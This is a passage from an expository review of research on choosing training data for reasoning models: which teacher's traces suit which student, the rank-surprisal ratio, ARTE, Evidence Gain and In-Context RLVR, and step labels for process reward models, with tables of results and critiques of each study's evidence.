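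| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 54.1 |

No teacher was best for every student, and a teacher's own ability was a poor predictor of how well it taught. GPT-OSS-120B was much better at mathematics than Qwen-3-8B but was a worse teacher for all five students. The ranking of some teachers also depended on the student. Training on R1's solutions rather than Qwen-3-8B's gave a score 2.5 points higher for the largest student but 5.4 points lower for Qwen-3-4B. One would expect such reversals if the best solutions depend on the student.

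But the students agreed more than they differed. Phi-4 was the worst teacher for all five. QwQ-32B was never more than 1.2 points behind the best teacher, and the tiny Qwen-3-4B-Thinking never more than 0.9. Yang and colleagues cite that small teacher as an example of a poor match for the strongest student, yet it came within 0.6 points of the best result. A developer who picked either of these two for every student would have lost very little. (Four of the five students were Qwen models, as were all the winning teachers, so a more varied set of students might agree less.)

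The researchers did not remove wrong solutions from the main comparison. The share of checkable answers that were wrong ranged from 14 to 22 per cent across teachers, which is too narrow a range to explain gaps of more than 20 points between them.

### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues wanted a measure that would penalise traces that are too strange for the student as well as those that are too predictable. They combined surprisal with rank. The rank of a token is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, so the most probable token has rank 1. A token can be improbable and still have a good rank if the student spread its probability over many options. For a whole trace,

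rank-surprisal ratio = sum of the tokens' ranks / sum of their surprisals

where any rank above 100 counts as 100. Lower is better.

A trace of two tokens with ranks 2 and 3 and surprisals 2 and 3 has a ratio of 5/5 = 1. The student gave these tokens probabilities of only about 14 and 5 per cent, but they were among its first few choices. If both tokens have rank 1 and surprisal 0.1, the ratio is 2/0.2 = 10. The student already gave each of these tokens a probability of about 90 per cent, so it has little to learn from them. Strange tokens also score badly: ranks of 80 and 120 and surprisals of 7 and 8 give a ratio of (80 + 100)/15 = 12, with the rank of 120 capped at 100.

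Real traces mix all three kinds of token, and the averages for whole datasets lay between about 2.6 and 4.1. In one example, the teacher GPT-OSS-20B wrote clipped notes such as "Check no extra trick", whose words were far down the list of predictions of the student, Qwen-2.5-7B. The teacher Nemotron wrote "But the problem doesn't mention the height", in which nearly every word was the student's first choice. A reader would surely find Nemotron's sentence clearer, but both scored poorly on the ratio, and neither teacher was among the best for this student.

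Dividing one sum by the other also avoids extreme values. A token that the student is almost certain of has a surprisal near zero, so its ratio is enormous. Averaging the ratios of single tokens produced values in the tens of millions.

### How well the ratio predicts

For each student, the researchers ranked the 11 teachers twice, once by the ratio and once by the student's accuracy after training. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.86 over the five students, where 1 would be a perfect match.

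| Measure of a teacher's traces | Average correlation with student accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 |
| Counts of certain words, plus length | 0.65 |
| Average rank | 0.59 |
| Quality as judged by a language model | 0.52 |
| Local surprisal | 0.51 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.33 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 0.23 |

Local surprisal, modelled on the score that worked so well for Just and colleagues, was hardly better here than the ordinary average. This result partly fails to replicate theirs, although the versions were not identical and the first test had only three teachers. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a more elaborate method, which examines how a teacher's examples would change the student's parameters. The method reached 0.59.

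The second row of the table is more surprising. This measure doesn't depend on the student and rewards length and words such as "check", "verify", "perhaps" and "might", yet it predicted better than probability did. These words are signs of hesitation and self-checking, which the simulated annotator tended to mark down when both solutions were correct. The correlation doesn't show that the words themselves help, since a teacher that uses them often may differ in many other ways.

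The correlation of 0.86 is probably somewhat too high. It falls to 0.70 when ranks are counted only up to 50, or when the limit is removed, and the researchers give no independent reason for setting the limit at 100. They call the measure robust to reasonable changes in the limit, but the result at 50 suggests otherwise. Part of the correlation also comes from three weak teachers, Phi-4 and the two GPT-OSS models, which had the highest ratios for every student. Without them, the published scores give an average correlation of about 0.7. That is still useful for prediction, but it is based on eight teachers per student and a single subject.

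The ratio is also less specific to the student than the idea behind it suggests. Calculating it with one fixed model, Qwen-3-14B, for all five students still gave a correlation of 0.79. The ratio therefore seems to measure mostly a quality that makes traces good for many students.

### Choosing a trace for each problem

The ratio can also be used to pick individual traces. For each of the 5,000 problems, Yang and colleagues chose one of 33 candidate traces, three from each teacher. The first four numeric columns compare ways of choosing the trace, and the last two show a student's results when all its traces came from one teacher.

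| Student | Random | Most probable | Highest AI-judged quality | Lowest ratio | QwQ-32B only | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.2 |

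The ratio was better than the other three selection methods for every student. Discarding wrong answers first, wherever a correct one was available, lowered the average over the five students from 51.3 to 50.7. So the ratio's advantage did not come from finding correct solutions, and wrong ones did surprisingly little harm.

The column for AI-judged quality is the most relevant to human ranking. The judge, a Qwen model, scored traces for accuracy, rigour, completeness, efficiency and presentation, much as a careful reader might. In every case, students trained on its choices did better than those trained on random traces, and at least as well as those trained on the most probable ones. Judging quality without considering the student was therefore a fair way to choose traces, though not the best. It is unknown whether people would choose as well as this judge, because nobody asked readers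 to rate these traces.

Selecting traces by the ratio scored 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than using QwQ-32B throughout. Much of its success came from choosing that teacher, which supplied 45 to 77 per cent of the selected traces. The researchers repeated the test with seven teachers, leaving out QwQ-32B and three others. Qwen-2.5-7B then scored 50.0, better than the 47.3 it reached with random traces but worse than the 52.0 it reached with Qwen-3-8B alone. The selections still differed between students, as Qwen-3-8B supplied 38 per cent of the traces for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16 per cent for Qwen-3-14B.

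A further test used the ratio to choose one of six teachers, based on 200 sample traces from each. This method selected Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for all five students. That model was the best teacher for three of them and close to the best for Llama, which again suggests that a good general-purpose teacher works nearly as well as one chosen for each student.

Selection can also discard useful traces. Training on 55,000 traces, one from each teacher for every problem, raised Llama-3.1-8B to 41.5 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for the 5,000 selected traces. The full set was slightly better for two other students and worse for the remaining two. When training takes little compute, a developer may not need to choose between A and B.

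### Small students and competing rules

Selection might matter more for very small students, which have less capacity to spare. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, worked with Flan-T5 models, most of them under a billion parameters. Their score looks at the answer and ignores how probable the reasoning is:

difficulty = perplexity of the correct answer given the question and the reasoning / perplexity of the correct answer given the question alone

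A value below 1 means that the reasoning made the correct answer easier for the student to predict. If the perplexity of "12" falls from 8 to 2 when the student is given solution B, B's difficulty is 0.25. The researchers thus choose training material by how much it helps the student answer, but they measure this on the original question, whose answer the solution may already contain.

Their method first removes wrong reasoning until the share of correct examples reaches a set threshold, then drops near-duplicates, and finally keeps the three least difficult solutions to each question. Training on this smaller set gave accuracy an average of 4.6 points higher than training on the unfiltered set. The unfiltered set contained more wrong solutions, so correctness may explain part of the gain. The score also favours correct reasoning, since a wrong argument usually makes the right answer less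 likely. For the three smallest students, more than half of the total improvement came from one task, tracking objects that people swap. On GSM8K, the smallest student's accuracy rose from 2.6 to 7.0 per cent.

Other methods for choosing reasoning use conflicting criteria. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) applies the preference for low perplexity while the teacher is still writing. The teacher proposes several continuations, and one is kept based on the student's probabilities. *MI-Distillation* (2026) first discards wrong solutions and then looks for surprising tokens that are still within the student's reach, an idea similar to the rank-surprisal ratio. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) favours sentences whose probabilities suggest they came from the teacher, so it deliberately selects text the student would not have written.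 The first and last of these methods could easily make opposite choices between a familiar solution and an unfamiliar one.

Models learn some tasks better from answers alone than from answers with reasoning. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, either with answers alone or with reasoning before each answer, which GPT-3.5 had written and which was kept only if it led to the correct answer. Adding reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematical datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. When the researchers trained other models and used reasoning from stronger ones on six of the tasks, reasoning still lowered accuracy on some of them. In those cases, the task mattered more than how well the solutions suited the model.

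## Ranking solutions by how well they serve as examples

A developer can rank two correct solutions to a percentage problem, A and B, by how well each helps a student model solve similar problems, rather than by asking people which is better. The developer shows the model A as an in-context example, counts its correct answers to 40 other percentage problems, and repeats the test with B. If the model gets 22 right after A and 26 after B, B ranks higher. The developer can record this result as a preference label, as with a person's choice, and use it for DPO training.

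The test measures how much a solution in the prompt helps a model answer questions, and it takes far less compute than training two copies of a model. Its appeal also depends on the hope that a solution that helps in the prompt will help when the model trains on it.

### Training a teacher on its student's results

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation*, built a method called ARTE on this hope. They cite theoretical work that describes in-context learning as a hidden form of gradient descent, the procedure by which models train. Their teacher was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and their student was Gemma-2B. The 23 tasks came from Big-Bench-Hard, a collection that ranges from logic puzzles to film recommendations. For each task, the method has five steps:

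1. The teacher reads three sample questions and writes 250 new ones. It solves each of them four times in different styles, such as plain steps, mathematical symbols or an explanation for a five-year-old.
2. The student sees one question with one solution as a worked example, then answers 40 test questions from the same task. The share it gets right is the solution's score. A question's score is the average over its four solutions.
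3. The highest-scoring solution to each question becomes "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". The researchers also pair 50 high-scoring questions with 50 low-scoring ones.
4. DPO trains the teacher on both kinds of pair.
5. The teacher writes fresh questions and solutions, and the student trains on them by supervised fine-tuning.

The "student preferences" in the title are therefore test results rather than opinions. The researchers also don't describe a separate check that the solutions are correct. A wrong solution will often mislead the student and score badly, so the pairs reflect correctness as well as usefulness.

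The table shows Gemma-2B's accuracy after training on different combinations of questions and solutions. In the second row, the original teacher's solutions score highest of the four.

| Training data | No examples in the test prompt | Three examples in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 35.6% |
| Original teacher's questions and solutions | 37.6% | 40.0% |
| Original questions, trained teacher's solutions | 37.9% | 41.3% |
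| Trained teacher's questions, original teacher's solutions | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Trained teacher's questions and solutions | 42.0% | 43.4% |

The full ARTE method raised accuracy by 4.4 and 3.4 points over the original teacher, and most of this gain came from better questions. Changing only the solutions added 0.4 and 1.3 points. With 6,261 test questions, chance could explain the first of these differences and possibly the second. Liu and colleagues also remark that questions seem to matter more than solutions. ARTE is therefore good evidence for choosing which questions to give a student model, but weak evidence for choosing between A and B, which answer the same question.

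A small experiment in the paper's appendix tests that choice. The researchers kept the original questions and trained one copy of the student on the highest-scoring solution to each, and another on a solution picked at random. The first scored 40.04 per cent and the second 39.94, so the ranking made no measurable difference to training, even though it came from the student's own results.

One possible reason is noise, since chance alone can easily move a student's score by 8 points when it gets about 40 per cent of 40 questions right. The effect is smaller when comparing solutions tested on the same questions. The researchers' explanation is that mixing several styles of solution within one task makes it harder for a small model to learn. A third copy, trained on a single style of reasoning within each task, reached 42.12 per cent. If they are right, a solution's value depends partly on the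 other solutions in the dataset, which testing one solution at a time cannot measure.

The appendix also gives 42.78 per cent for the trained teacher's solutions to the original questions, but the main results give 41.30 per cent for that combination and 42.78 per cent for the reverse one. If 41.30 is correct, the trained teacher's solutions did worse than sticking to one style. If the main results swap the two labels, solutions mattered more than questions.

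A similar method, which kept the questions fixed and scored the solutions, had more success. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, had Llama3-8B solve 1,564 mathematical problems 32 times each. They then gave the same model each solution as an example and tested it on similar problems. Half of a solution's score came from the model's results on those similar problems and half from the solution's own correctness. After DPO on pairs of solutions with clearly different scores, the model solved 32.2 per cent of 500 test problems, compared with 29.0 per cent before training and 30.4 per cent after DPO on correctness alone. The gain over correctness alone is nine problems, so it could be luck. The model that improved was also the one that wrote the solutions, not a separate student.

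Ning and colleagues report that the solutions with better exam results also had clearer and more accurate logic. In one of their pairs, both solutions were correct, but the loser was wordy and did not carry over to similar problems. Many readers would have made the same choice. (Among the ARTE solutions, too, longer was not better. In the two tasks that the researchers plotted, the best scores went to solutions of moderate length, between 50 and 100 words.)

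The exam only works if its problems resemble the one in the example. Ning and colleagues mostly used copies of the same problem with different numbers. When they instead took the nearest problems from an ordinary training set, the scores helped pick out correct answers only where a close match existed. Close matches for A and B are easy to get because anyone can write more percentage problems. But the choice of problems can determine whether A or B scores higher. B should do well on an exam full of 15s and 35s, and less well on one full of 17s.

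### Does each student need its own ranking?

Liu and colleagues tested how much the best material differs between models by using a teacher trained for Gemma-2B with three other students. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.9 points for CodeGemma-2B and by 2.1 to 3.1 points for Qwen1.5-1.8B, but did not rise for Gemma-7B. They conclude that models of similar size benefit from similar examples.

One larger model is weak evidence for a rule about size. The three student models also weren't a fully independent test of the method, because the researchers had used results from all three to pick the 40 test questions that best separated strong performance from weak.

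Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) found wider transfer with a later method, described in *Montessori-Instruct*. They trained a teacher to suit a student with 1.1 billion parameters, and the teacher's data then improved four students with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recommend scoring with a small model and then giving the data to larger ones. This transfer fits the experiments with eleven teachers and five students, in which a few teachers were good for nearly every student.

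### Measuring the effect of training itself

*Montessori-Instruct* also removes the need to assume that in-context results predict training results. It takes the student through a single training step on one candidate example and checks what happens to its loss on a set of reference answers:

influence = loss before the step − loss after the step

A positive number means the step helped. Li and colleagues paired instructions with positive influence against instructions with negative influence and trained the teacher on 6,792 of these pairs by DPO. The teacher then wrote 10,000 examples of general requests and responses for the student.

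They compared this with having GPT-4o score the same candidates from 1 to 5 without information about the student. The influence method won 54.9 per cent of comparisons (corrected for length) against a student trained on the unoptimised teacher's data, while the judge's method won 53.4 per cent. The two methods were level on GSM8K. Measuring the effect on the student was therefore only slightly better than judging quality. The reference answers came from GPT-4 and a GPT-4 model decided the comparisons, which may have favoured the influence method because it rewards getting closer to GPT-4's answers.

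When the researchers ranked different responses to the same instruction instead of different instructions, the win rate fell to 51.6 per cent. They attributed this to the smaller range of options. As with ARTE, choosing among answers helped much less than choosing among questions. Perhaps choosing between nearly equal answers helps a learner little, whatever the ranking is based on.

Several methods try to account for the rest of the dataset when scoring an example. *Data Whisperer* (2025) puts random groups of fine-tuning examples in the prompt and scores each example by the model's average accuracy with the groups that included it. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) estimates how much an example adds to a random pool of training data. In three of its five instruction-tuning set-ups, a mixture of top-scored and random examples did better than top-scored examples alone. The examples that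 score best individually do not necessarily make the best set, which may explain the results for ARTE's top-scoring solutions.

Another approach gives the teacher the correct solution and rewards it for explaining that solution well. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) based the reward on the probability a student model assigns to the correct solution given the explanation. That reward alone would encourage the teacher to slip the answer into the explanation, so they subtract a penalty that grows when the teacher writes text to which the student would assign low probability given only the question.

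A 7-billion-parameter teacher trained this way wrote explanations for about 17,000 problems. A student of the same size trained on them averaged 49.5 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 46.6 per cent for one trained on edited traces from much larger reasoning models. For 32-billion-parameter students, the averages were 73.2 and 71.5 per cent. On AIME, each gain amounts to one problem out of 30. The comparison shows that traces from a leading reasoning model are not the best training material available, but it cannot show which of the reward, the author, the style and the access to solutions mattered, because all four changed at once.

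This kind of reward is weak evidence of transfer, because the student reads an explanation of the same problem it has to solve. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which studies models that tutor other models, uses a stricter test. At the end of the conversation, the student gets a new problem with the tutor's messages hidden, so it has nothing to copy.

Getting correct replies from students can also conflict with good teaching, as judged by a rubric. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) builds its DPO pairs using both the predicted chance that the student's next reply is correct and a score for teaching quality. Putting more weight on correct replies generally lowered the quality score, but the conflict was serious only at the extreme. With intermediate weights, the tutor kept most of the quality and still drew out many more correct replies.

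### Evidence Gain

Counting right answers is a blunt measure, since an example may make a model's reasoning better without changing any final answer. Mei and colleagues use log-probabilities instead. Their measure, Evidence Gain, is the average rise in the log-probability of reference solutions to other problems when a candidate solution comes first:

Evidence Gain = average of [log P(reference | candidate, its problem) − log P(reference | its problem)]

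Here "its problem" means the problem the reference solves. The candidate comes with its own question. Suppose two references have log-probabilities of −40 and −60 when nothing precedes them.

| Candidate in front | First reference | Second reference | Evidence Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | −39 | −60 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| Solution B | −38 | −59 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 |

B has the higher Evidence Gain because it is more helpful for predicting good solutions to other problems. Using many of these reference solutions prevents a chance resemblance to one of them from deciding the result.

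The researchers tested whether the measure correlates with solution quality, using two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 3,000 problems eight times. The researchers kept only the correct solutions, 12,251 from the smaller model and 16,910 from the larger. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlation of several measures with that score.

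| Measure | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Gain | 0.405 | 0.444 |
| Log-probability of the solution | 0.129 | 0.178 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 0.079 | 0.109 |
| Length | −0.147 | −0.161 |

Evidence Gain does far better than the alternatives, including log-probability, which several selection rules in the fine-tuning studies are based on. But its correlation of 0.4 is moderate. When two measures have bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of this size means they put about 64 per cent of random pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

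The correlation also pools solutions to thousands of different problems, so part of it may arise because some problems lead to tidy solutions and others to messy ones. To choose between A and B, we need the correlation among solutions to the same problem, which could be higher or lower.

### From an example in the prompt to a weight on the reward

One could multiply RLVR's reward for a correct solution by a factor that increases with Evidence Gain. This would be slow, because scoring about 12,000 solutions took around 80 hours. Mei and colleagues propose a shortcut called In-Context RLVR. Before the model attempts a training problem, they put a randomly chosen reference problem and its solution in the prompt. They don't change the reward, and argue that this has nearly the same effect as multiplying it.

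The argument uses the symmetry of Bayes' rule: if seeing text X makes text Y twice as probable, then seeing Y makes X twice as probable. Applied to a reference solution and a solution the model might write, it gives

P(solution | question, example) = P(solution | question) × e^g

where g is the rise in the reference's log-probability when the solution comes first. Suppose a model writes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1, and that an example has g = 0 for A and g = 0.69 for B. With the example in the prompt, A stays at 0.3 and B doubles to 0.2. Training now meets B twice as often and rewards it each time. The expected reward is the same as if B had appeared at its usual rate and earned double.

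Over many examples, the weight on a solution is the average of e^g. For the two candidates in the Evidence Gain table, that is (e¹ + e⁰)/2 = 1.86 for A and (e² + e¹)/2 = 5.05 for B. The exponential of Evidence Gain is slightly lower, at 1.65 and 4.48. A solution with rises of 3 and 0 has the same Evidence Gain as B but a weight of 10.5. In practice, the logarithm of the weight correlates fairly closely with Evidence Gain, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82.

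The first step is the weak point. Bayes' rule holds for any single, consistent set of probabilities, but a language model computes the two sides of the equation from different texts, one with the example first and the other with the solution first. The equation holds only if the model assigns the two solutions together the same probability in either order. An exact Bayesian reasoner would do this, but nothing in a neural network's training guarantees it, and Mei and colleagues do not test it.

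They do test another assumption, that the bare text of an unrelated question has no effect on a solution's probability. Adding such a question changed log-probabilities by 3.84 per cent on average, which they call negligible. But for a solution with a log-probability of −500, that is a change of about 19, and because the derivation exponentiates these numbers, a change of 19 becomes a factor of more than a hundred million. Such errors are not small, although they may partly cancel over many questions.

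The paper's results also suggest that the models are not exact Bayesians. The probabilities of all possible solutions add up to one with or without an example, so an example can only make some solutions more probable by making others less so. An exact Bayesian's average gain over everything it writes therefore cannot be above zero. But the 7B model's average gain was positive at every level of judged quality. That average covers only correct solutions, about 70 per cent of the total, so very negative gains for the wrong ones could bring the overall average down to zero or below. A more likely explanation is that almost any worked mathematics makes further worked mathematics easier to predict.

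The two procedures would differ even for a perfect Bayesian, because ordinary reward weighting uses a fixed weight, whereas here the weight depends on the model and changes as the model trains. The derivation is best seen as a reason to expect some pressure towards solutions with high Evidence Gain, but it does not show how strong that pressure is.

### What produced the gains in accuracy

Mei and colleagues tested In-Context RLVR by adding it to DAPO, a refinement of the group-based algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and giving the model an example in six of the eight attempts at each problem. The average score over six mathematical benchmarks, tested without examples, rose by 2.5 points at both model sizes, from 53.9 to 56.4 per cent for the 1.5B model and from 65.3 to 67.8 per cent for the 7B model. Training took less than 5 per cent longer. The method beat the best rival algorithm by 0.7 points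 on the 1.5B model and 0.5 points on the 7B model.

During training, Evidence Gain and judged quality both rose faster than under plain DAPO. The theory predicts this, but one would also expect it if the model were learning to imitate the style of the polished solutions that appear in most of its training.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) also puts solved examples in RLVR prompts, at first half the time and then less and less often. It offers a third explanation for the benefit, which is exploration: a model that rarely solves a problem gets little reward to learn from, and examples help it find its first correct solutions. Accuracy rose on all ten combinations of model and task in the main experiment, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. In an unfamiliar programming language, it rose from 5.0 to 26.3 per cent.

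Mei and colleagues found their largest gains on the hardest third of problems, where accuracy rose from 23.1 to 26.0 per cent in one case and from 39.2 to 43.2 per cent in another. They take this to mean that solution quality matters most on hard problems. But a model also needs the most help finding any correct solution to these problems, so better exploration would produce the same pattern.

When the examples came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which does not write a long trace before its solution, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points instead of 2.5. Better examples helped more, as the theory implies, but they might equally have helped by guiding exploration better or by showing a better style. Weighting the rewards explicitly by Evidence Gain, with no examples in the prompt, would separate these explanations, but it would take a lot of computation, and Mei and colleagues did not try it.

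Random examples may also have a drawback. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning with random examples in the prompt left a model poor at using relevant ones, because the training had never required it to use them. If In-Context RLVR had the same side effect, the model would gradually lose the ability to use relevant examples, which the weighting relies on. Mei and colleagues' runs showed no sign of this, as the correlation between Evidence Gain and judged quality stayed near 0.4 throughout.

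### How much of Evidence Gain is readability?

Of the eight aspects of quality that the judge scored, clarity had the highest correlation with Evidence Gain, at 0.45. Completeness had the lowest, at 0.27. This looks like direct support for the view that readers and models want the same things. (The researchers point out that nearly all correct solutions are fairly complete, which leaves less variation for any measure to pick up.)

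The judge's instructions weaken that support. The judge is told to watch for frequent use of "wait" and "hold on", to mark down reasoning that "wanders" or "second-guesses itself", and to reserve the top score for textbook quality. It is also asked whether the solution would be valuable as a learning reference. The score therefore builds in assumptions about what makes a good example, including a penalty for backtracking. Whether backtracking helps a model learn is disputed, and in the comparison of eleven teachers, words such as "check" and "perhaps" were associated with better training results.

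The references also favor tidy candidates. Each reference is the polished solution that DeepSeek-R1 writes after its reasoning trace, with the trace removed. A tidy candidate probably makes this kind of text more predictable, whether or not its reasoning is useful. If the references had been R1's raw traces, candidates that ramble in the same way might have ranked higher.

The human check in the paper's appendix does not remove this doubt. Four experts used the judge's rubric to score 100 correct solutions by the 1.5B model. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.74 on average, about as strongly as with one another's. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric as people do. But the experts did not choose the rubric, and the paper reports no correlation between their scores and Evidence Gain. If the experts' scores were related to Evidence Gain only through the judge's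 score, that correlation would be about 0.3 (0.405 × 0.74).

Among correct solutions to mathematical problems, those that a careful reader would call clear tend to make other clear solutions more probable when used as examples. This agreement between human judgement and usefulness as an example is modest and partly built into the measure, so it is compatible with the opposite ordering that Bhambri and colleagues found when student models were trained on R1's traces.

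Raising the probability a model assigns to reference solutions doesn't guarantee more correct answers, either. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave reasoning models R1's traces for problems closely related to the one they had to solve. Accuracy fell for all five models on both benchmarks. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. One of the five models was the 7B model whose average Evidence Gain had been positive throughout.

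Wang and colleagues trace the losses to models copying steps from the example when the two problems were worded similarly, and failing to adapt its method when the problems differed in structure. In one case, the example forbade adjacent pairs and the new problem forbade three in a row, but the model still forbade pairs. The losses also count against the theory behind ARTE. These 7B and 32B distilled models had benefited from training on R1's traces, so if reading an example worked like a further step of training, reading more such traces should not have hurt. Removing the example before the model wrote its final answer recovered some of the loss, but accuracy remained lower than with no example.

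## Ranking reasoning by the model's answers and confidence

Testing a solution as an example requires other problems like the one it solves, so it is often simpler to observe the model on the original problem. A developer can check how often the model finishes a partial solution correctly, how much probability it assigns to the known answer after a piece of reasoning, or where it was unsure as it wrote. Researchers have used each of these signals to rank reasoning without asking readers to judge it.

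### Counting successful continuations

Suppose a model begins calculating 15 per cent of 80 in two different ways, once with "10 per cent of 80 is 8", as in solution B, and once with "15 per cent is 3/20". Both statements are true. To compare them, a developer has the model finish the solution eight times from each start and counts the correct answers. If six continuations from the first start reach 12 and only two from the second do, the estimated values of the two starts are 6/8 = 0.75 and 2/8 = 0.25. The developer can then record a preference for starting with 10 per cent.

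The value depends on the model as well as the step. A model that is bad at multiplying fractions will often fail after "15 per cent is 3/20", while a stronger one might reach 12 every time from either start. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate. If both starts led to the right answer half the time, a gap of four or more correct answers would appear in about 8 per cent of comparisons.

Developers mostly use such counts to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. People originally provided the step labels. For the 2023 dataset PRM800K, annotators judged whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct. According to *StepWiser* (2025), this work was the first to show that a reward model trained on step labels is much better at picking a good answer from several candidates than one trained only on final outcomes. But labelling every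 step by hand is too much work for larger and harder datasets.

Math-Shepherd, a method published later in 2023, replaced the annotators with continuations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its rule for a step as

label = 1 if at least one sampled continuation reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

Researchers call this a hard label. A soft label keeps the share of successes, such as 0.75 or 0.25. With hard labels, both ways of starting get a 1, so neither ranks above the other.

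### Continuations against human labels

Developers now also use language models to judge each step directly, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared all these sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each.

The researchers tested the reward model in two ways. In one test, it had to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there was none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and sound solutions. In the other, it picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers counted how often the pick had the right final answer.

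| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, the researchers' data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding mistakes, although there were far fewer of them. They covered only problems from the MATH dataset, but the model trained on them also did best on two sets of harder problems. Continuations did best only on GSM8K.

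On the best-of-eight test, the researchers' continuations did best and human labels came third. The differences are small, and the test is a poor measure of step labels because it counts only final answers. It doesn't penalise a reward model for approving a flawed argument that happens to reach the right number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents process reward models as better than majority voting because they can separate good and bad reasoning that leads to the same answer. On this test, however, a majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2 per cent, higher than any of the four reward models.

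Zhang and colleagues also looked at solutions with a right answer but a mistake in the steps. On the largest set, 259 olympiad-level solutions, the reward model trained on human labels found the mistake in 28.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Human labels are much more useful than raw continuations for checking whether two solutions with the right answer are both sound.

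A later paper, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), explains why continuations mislead. Seven models produced hard labels for steps that people had already labelled, and their labels matched the human ones on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps. Sometimes a model noticed a wrong step and corrected it, so the step counted as right, and sometimes a model failed after a good step, so the step counted as wrong. Bigger models were no better, and a general model with 32 billion parameters agreed with people slightly less often than a mathematical model with 1.5 billion.

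Language-model judges may agree more closely with people. In *PRO-Step* (2026), the researchers checked a judge's step labels on 50 attempts at questions that required searching for information, and agreed with 84 per cent of the labels. But the sample was small, and judging whether a search was sensible is a different task from checking a proof.

Developers can reduce errors in continuation labels. Xie and colleagues used a language model to discount continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, then used the reward model to revise labels that differed strongly from its predictions. This raised F1 from 30.4 to 57.4.

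*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrected for the model's ability. For steps just before a suspected mistake, it divided the step's value by the model's success rate from scratch, with a maximum of 1. If the model solves 15 per cent of 80 from scratch in only two of eight attempts, then two successes in eight after the step "15 per cent is 3/20" are no evidence against that step, and its corrected value is 0.25/0.25 = 1. The best SCAN reward model reached an F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on human labels. It was also slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions (70.1 against 69.3 per cent).

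Ding and colleagues' model does worse on hard problems than on average. On OlympiadBench, it recognised only 48 per cent of the fully correct solutions as correct, while the model trained on human labels recognised 87 per cent. A developer who used Ding and colleagues' model to choose among correct solutions would reject about half of them for mistakes they did not contain.

Combining methods gave the strongest results. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was, or that there was none. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 1.5 million such solutions scored 73.5 for finding mistakes and 67.6 per cent on best of eight, higher than any model in the table. Human step labels were therefore better for finding mistakes than raw continuations or the language-model judge alone, but not better than SCAN's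 corrected continuations, at least on average, or the large dataset on which continuations and a judge agreed.

### Values for steps that are both correct

All these tests are about finding mistakes, and neither way of starting on 15 per cent of 80 contains one. Ignoring the difference between 6 successes out of 8 and 2 out of 8 worked best for finding mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues required more successes before counting a step as correct, the reward model got worse on both tests. After filtering, hard labels also worked much better than soft ones. Soft labels gave many correct steps a value below 1, which made it harder for the reward model to separate them from wrong ones.

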